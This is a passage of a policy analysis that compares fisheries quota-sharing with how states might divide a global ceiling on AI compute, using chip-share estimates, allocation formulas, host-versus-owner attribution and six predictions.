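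None of the three proposals has taken effect, and as of December 2026 no agreement between states appears to limit the size of training runs, the total compute used for AI or the number of chips a country may own. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist, and warned that by the time it did, advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

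## How a shared compute ceiling might be divided, and what the fisheries predict

If states ever had to divide a global ceiling on AI compute, they would start from a much more unequal position than most fishing states do. About three-quarters of the world's capacity is in the United States, according to counts of AI chips. Any rule that gives weight to something other than existing compute would therefore take most of the quota it reallocates from the United States.

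### Who has the compute in late 2026

The best recent figures on where AI compute ends up come from customs records and Chinese production data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that since 2022 about 72 per cent has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still growing, and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the country to have 80 per cent of the world's computing power by 2028, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026).

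Figures for other places are much rougher. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, puts Europe at about 5 per cent, mostly in the Nordic countries. India has less than 2 per cent, according to Basis Point Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI*. Most states have almost nothing. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a study that found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment to train models.

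The world's AI compute is easiest to express in H100 equivalents. Google held about 5 million at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so the world had about 20 million. Capacity has been doubling every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which implies about 40 million by the end of July 2026. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites equal about 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the total, which implies a similar total of 44 million. Some of those sites are unfinished, so the true figure may be lower.

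### Five ways to divide 40 million chips

If states agreed to freeze the world's AI compute at 40 million H100s, each percentage point would equal 400,000 H100s, eight times the national allowance in the US rule of 2025. The table shows five ways to divide the ceiling among the United States, China, the EU, India, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Belize, a small state that entered both the Atlantic tuna and jack mackerel fisheries late.

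| Share of the ceiling, % (rounded) | Past training | Installed chips | Equal shares | Population | Mixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 72 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 51.3 |
| China | 18 | 10 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| European Union | 1 | 4 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| India | under 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| UAE | under 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Belize | none | none | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
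| All others | under 1 | 12 | 83.4 | 55.2 | 27.8 |

In the column for installed chips, only the American and Chinese shares are Epoch AI's estimates. The others are assumptions that fit the rough estimates above, and the UAE's is little more than a guess. The first column is also an assumption. Poleg's data dashboard shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, says American developers made about 70 per cent of the most compute-intensive language models of recent years.

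The mixed formula uses the percentages from the worked example of the Indian Ocean draft, with population in place of special requirements:

share = 0.7 × share of chips + 0.1 × equal share + 0.2 × share of population

Dividing the ceiling by past training would favour the two leaders more than dividing it by installed chips, because much of the world's AI compute is used for other things. Epoch AI estimates that most of it probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A country with many data centres but no leading developer would therefore want negotiators to count chips.

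Under the mixed formula, China's share hardly changes, because its large population makes up for what it loses on chips. The United States loses almost 21 percentage points, or about 8.3 million H100s, twice what China has now. This puts the United States in the position of Arden, the distant-water state in the earlier examples, except that Arden held 60 or 70 per cent of the catch history and had rivals with substantial fleets. The formula looks like a moderate compromise, and every large party except the United States would probably support it, but the United States could block it.

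Equal shares raise the question of who counts as a state. The EU would receive 14 per cent if each of its 27 members gets its own share, but only 0.6 per cent if it counts as one party, as it does in the tuna commissions.

Belize would go from nothing to about 21,000 H100s under the mixed formula, but it might not be able to use them. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models the trade in AI computing across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent, because everyone pays about the same for hardware. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel the benefit of cheap electricity. A small state would therefore have good reason to lease its quota to a foreign company, much as Ecuador passed its first jack mackerel quotas to Chile. Leasing would bring in money but not build a domestic industry.

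### Credit for the host or for the owner

If an American company owns the chips in a data centre in Finland, Finland could claim them because they are on its territory, and the United States could claim them because it has authority over its own companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that international law recognizes both grounds for jurisdiction. This dispute would resemble the one over tuna that a Spanish vessel catches off Seychelles.

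Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 48 per cent of them by value, and 56 per cent of those with reported AI uses. The next table uses the second figure for a rough conversion from host country to owner, moving 56 per cent of the compute in every country except China to the United States.

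| Share of the ceiling, % (rounded) | Chips credited to host | Chips credited to owner | Mixed formula, host | Mixed formula, owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 82.1 | 51.3 | 58.4 |
| China | 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| European Union | 4 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| India | 1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| UAE | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Belize | none | none | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If negotiators divided the ceiling by chips alone, counting chips by owner instead of host country would reduce the EU's quota by about 900,000 H100s, more than half. The conversion from host to owner is crude because the researchers counted planned projects as well as finished ones, they could not identify the operator for a quarter of the AI projects by value, and an operator doesn't always own the chips. The American share also varies by country. But the direction of the change is fairly certain, since five American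 companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

India and the European Commission have both promoted local data centres as a way to gain digital sovereignty, but under an owner rule, a data centre run there by an American company would add nothing to their claim. Other governments would find the owner rule attractive. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) count nine positions in the AI supply chain for companies based in Switzerland but only one for activity on Swiss soil. For Vietnam, they count one for companies based there and four for activity on its soil. They add that neither kind of connection proves that a government has control.

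A state could also claim the compute that its companies rent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic have very few chips in its figures, although they train some of the world's leading models. Crediting those chips to the customers instead would move them between American companies without changing the national total. The change would matter more for China, whose companies rent compute abroad.

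China's share also depends heavily on the unit of measurement. 何 reports that China has about 18 per cent of AI chips by number but 10 per cent by performance. Europe 2031 puts its share by ownership at 11.5 per cent when measured by electricity use and about 5 per cent when measured in H100s, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, cites Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gives China 21 per cent of all computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent. Under a ceiling of 40 million H100s, China's claim could therefore be anywhere from about 2 million to 8.4 million.

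Better records would narrow that range only partly. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because of secrecy and limited coverage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. To get credit for these chips, China would have to admit to having them. Trade records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. When Peruvian and Russian records conflicted in a similar way, the South Pacific commission gave Russia no quota.

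### What governments outside the lead have asked for

So far these governments have asked for access to AI, money and training, not for a share of a compute ceiling. About 60 countries signed a statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that listed wider access to AI among its priorities, to narrow digital divides. That August the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on governing it, partly to address the gap in AI capacity between countries.

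India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the summits' focus moved from the existential risks of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in 2023, to AI's practical effects. India's government press office, PIB, complained in its account of the event that a few corporations control advanced AI infrastructure in many countries, "shaping who gets to innovate". The Indian government has responded by subsidizing access to more than 38,000 advanced chips, which it offers at 65 rupees an hour each. Even if all of them were H100s, they would have been less than 0.2 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

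None of these texts appears to demand a fixed quantity of compute for any country, which makes sense while there is no ceiling, because a state that wants more chips can try to buy them without taking anyone else's quota. In fishing, states first agreed in 1995 on general language about the needs of developing countries, and turned it into claims for particular tonnages later, once a commission had something to divide. If governments negotiated a compute ceiling, they would probably cite the Paris and New Delhi texts to support claims for particular shares.

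Several of them are also trying to attract data centres. Europe 2031 lists announced projects in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil totalling almost 24 gigawatts, more than it forecasts for all of Europe by 2031. Many of these projects may never open, but a government that has promised a gigawatt campus for 2030 would lose badly if negotiators divided a ceiling according to the chips each country had installed in 2026.

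### Six predictions

Nobody appears to have published work that compares fishing quotas with a compute ceiling. The predictions below are therefore inferences from the fisheries record, and they apply only if governments seriously negotiate a ceiling on total compute.

States would rush to acquire chips before the base date. Fleets sailed to the South Pacific for jack mackerel while governments were still negotiating the treaty, partly to build a catch record. The reward for doing the same with compute could be large. Epoch AI lists a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that might hold the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, though it calls the figure very rough. If the UAE had 400,000 already and opened this site before the base date while nobody else built anything, its share would be:

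(0.4 + 2.5) ÷ (40 + 2.5) = 6.8%

The EU would then have 3.8 per cent. A short warning period would favour countries that build quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds that large projects move fastest in the United States and the UAE, and slowest in Germany.

Chip makers are already close to full capacity, so a rush would mostly change who gets the chips. The signs might be government stockpiles, higher prices and old chips that owners keep running only to build a record of use. The prediction would be wrong if orders and construction continued on their earlier trend after talks began. Ordinary demand will make this hard to judge, as it did with jack mackerel. America's largest technology companies were already due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

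Negotiators would fight over the base year and attribution before they settled the ceiling. Since 2011, the Indian Ocean members have argued about whose catch history counts. With compute, the choice of year could matter even more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that China had about 40 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance at the start of 2022 and 15 per cent in March 2025. Under a ceiling of 40 million H100s, China would get 16 million with the first share and 6 million with the second. The paper describes the earlier figure as doubtful because it draws on data from few systems, but a Chinese negotiator would still have good reason to cite it.

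Growth makes an old base year harder to defend. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, total compute three years ago was about one thirty-sixth of today's. Growth has slowed since a surge in 2023, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still rising about 2.5-fold a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Latecomers could fairly object that an old base year is out of date, and leaders could reply that a recent one rewards rushing to add compute before the cap. A quick agreement on shares, or one that ignored past compute, would count against this prediction.

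The parties would raise the ceiling to satisfy their claims. The members of the Indian Ocean commission did this with yellowfin in 2026, mostly to restore limits that some of them already had. Suppose the United States claimed 72 per cent of the compute, based on its share of installed chips, China claimed Wu's 21 per cent, and all other countries claimed 78.6 per cent, based on their share of the world's population. The claims would total almost 172 per cent, and meeting them all would raise the ceiling from 40 million H100s to about 69 million. In fisheries, such an increase can be recognized by comparing the limit with scientists' published advice. An inflated compute ceiling would be harder to recognize because there is no accepted estimate of how much compute is safe. The best evidence against the prediction would be a ceiling that the parties calculated by a rule agreed in advance and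 did not change while they bargained over shares.

A first division of compute, even a temporary one, would probably become the starting point for the next, whatever the treaty said about precedent. Chile's share of jack mackerel hardly changed in the ten years after an emergency division meant for a single season. The prediction is somewhat weaker for chips than for fish or vessels. Owners replace AI chips every few years, so a treaty could move quota to latecomers as old chips were retired, without forcing anyone to shut down new ones. The prediction would be wrong if shares moved by many percentage points within the first decade.

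The largest holders of compute would make a deal among themselves first. The UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands divided most of the mackerel in 2025 and left about a fifth of the total for the EU, Greenland and Russia. The United States and China host about 82 per cent of AI compute, so a deal between them could cover a larger share than the four mackerel parties divided. One of the draft treaties already begins with these two countries. The others would then have to choose between the remaining 18 per cent and staying out. This prediction would be wrong if the first agreement included India, the EU and the Gulf states from the start.

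Some states would opt out. India, Oman and Somalia objected to the 2026 yellowfin limits, and Oman's catch was growing quickly. The states most likely to object to a compute ceiling would be those with large plans and a short record, such as India and the Gulf states. This is the least certain of the six predictions, because a state that objects may lose its supply of chips. The prediction would be wrong if a ceiling operated for several years and no state with more than 1 per cent of the world's compute stayed outside it or claimed an exemption.

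### Compute does not run out like fish

A ceiling on compute is harder to agree on than a catch limit. Iceland's catch leaves less for Norway, and overfishing shrinks the stock for both, but a data centre in Texas doesn't reduce what one in Mumbai can do. Fishing states that accept a low total can expect a larger stock later, so they may eventually catch more. States that limit compute gain only safety, which governments value very differently and cannot measure with a survey. Nor would a collapse in the supply of compute push reluctant states to negotiate, as the decline of jack mackerel did in the South Pacific.

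Compute is less abundant than this suggests, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that almost all the computing power behind leading models comes through a single chip foundry in Taiwan. As long as that foundry is short of capacity, a chip sold to a buyer in Texas is unavailable to one in Mumbai. A shared danger could also give governments a reason to accept limits, as a shared fish stock does, but only if they believe in the danger. Even belief may not be enough, since the mackerel states often accepted the scientists' warnings and still set quotas that exceeded the advice.

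### A few states and suppliers dominate

The concentration of compute should make a ceiling easier to enforce. In models of fishing agreements, cooperation is stable between two states but not among many. Chip suppliers also have leverage over buyers that no fisheries commission has over fleets. China is the main state with an alternative to these suppliers, though a weak one for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip maker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

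The conditions that make a ceiling easy to enforce may also make fair shares less likely. Most states without AI chips could not delay an agreement on shares as developing coastal states have done in fisheries, so the leading states would have little reason to offer them more than a token amount. Their shares may resemble the 0.1 per cent that each newcomer received in the South Pacific. The dispute would then be quieter than in fisheries but still unresolved.

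Concentration also gives one government a veto. The United States, with 72 per cent of the compute, would lose the most under nearly every formula and could end the talks by leaving. No mackerel state has ever held that large a share of the catch. A clause in the yellowfin agreement lets objectors with 15 per cent of the total cancel the limits. Any similar clause in a compute treaty would let the United States cancel the limits alone, and a threshold of 10 per cent would let China do the same.

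### Better software erodes a cap

Pacific island states have to cut the number of fishing days to offset better sonar and floating rafts. An aggregate ceiling on chips would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose better software doubled what developers could do with a given chip every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After five years, the same 40 million H100s would do 32 times as much. To hold the ceiling's effect constant, the parties would have to cut it to 1.25 million, a reduction of about 97 per cent, compared with the islands' 18 per cent over ten years in the earlier example.

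Improvements in software make a compute ceiling considerably harder to divide, because the total would have to fall every year, and fisheries commissions have settled most of their disputes over shares when there was more to divide. Better software would also help some states more than others, and inspectors could not count it as they count chips.

The parties could reduce the problem by fixing percentages once and letting a formula like the one for South Pacific albacore lower the total. But several albacore states already want to phase in their cuts, which are much smaller than those a compute treaty would need. A treaty that halved every state's chips each year would require more commitment than any fisheries commission has shown.

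### Military power is at stake

Extra compute could make a state a threat to its rivals, whereas a few thousand extra tonnes of mackerel do not make Norway a threat to Iceland. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that authoritarian states that led in AI could use it for "military dominance abroad", and Bessent calls AI a strategic contest with China. A government that thinks in these terms will care about its rival's share as much as its own, so the usual ways of settling a fisheries dispute stop working. A larger total doesn't help a state that fears the gap between its share and its rival's, and money can't easily compensate it for losing a lead. Iceland accepted less mackerel in return for access to its neighbours' waters, but it is hard to think of anything China could offer the United States in return for an equal share of compute.

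Rival powers have nevertheless divided military strength before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleships in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3, which roughly followed the fleets they had. The treaty held for over a decade, so military stakes don't rule out agreed shares. It ended partly because Japan, the last of the three to become a naval power, would no longer accept the smaller share. New entrants to fisheries have raised a similar objection to quotas based on past catch.

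### A breach could do harm at once

Mackerel fleets exceeded the scientific advice for 16 years before the stock fell below its critical level. Overfishing usually does its damage slowly, so fisheries commissions can tolerate some cheating, correct a quota later and let an objecting state stay outside the agreement for a season. People who want to limit AI training fear that a single forbidden run could produce a system nobody can control. If they are right, an agreement that covered 90 per cent of compute might fail completely because of the remaining 10 per cent. A holdout could therefore demand more in return for joining, and the leading states would have a much stronger motive to prevent opt-outs than fishing states have had.

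The danger of one large run is mainly a reason for a per-run threshold, which needs no national shares. A state that exceeded its share of an aggregate ceiling by 5 per cent, spread over many small runs, would probably do no more immediate harm than a fleet that exceeded its quota. But a state with a very large share would already have the chips for a run above the threshold, and could start one before inspectors had time to respond. Other parties would therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep any single share small, whereas dividing the ceiling by past use would give the largest shares to the states that have used the most compute.
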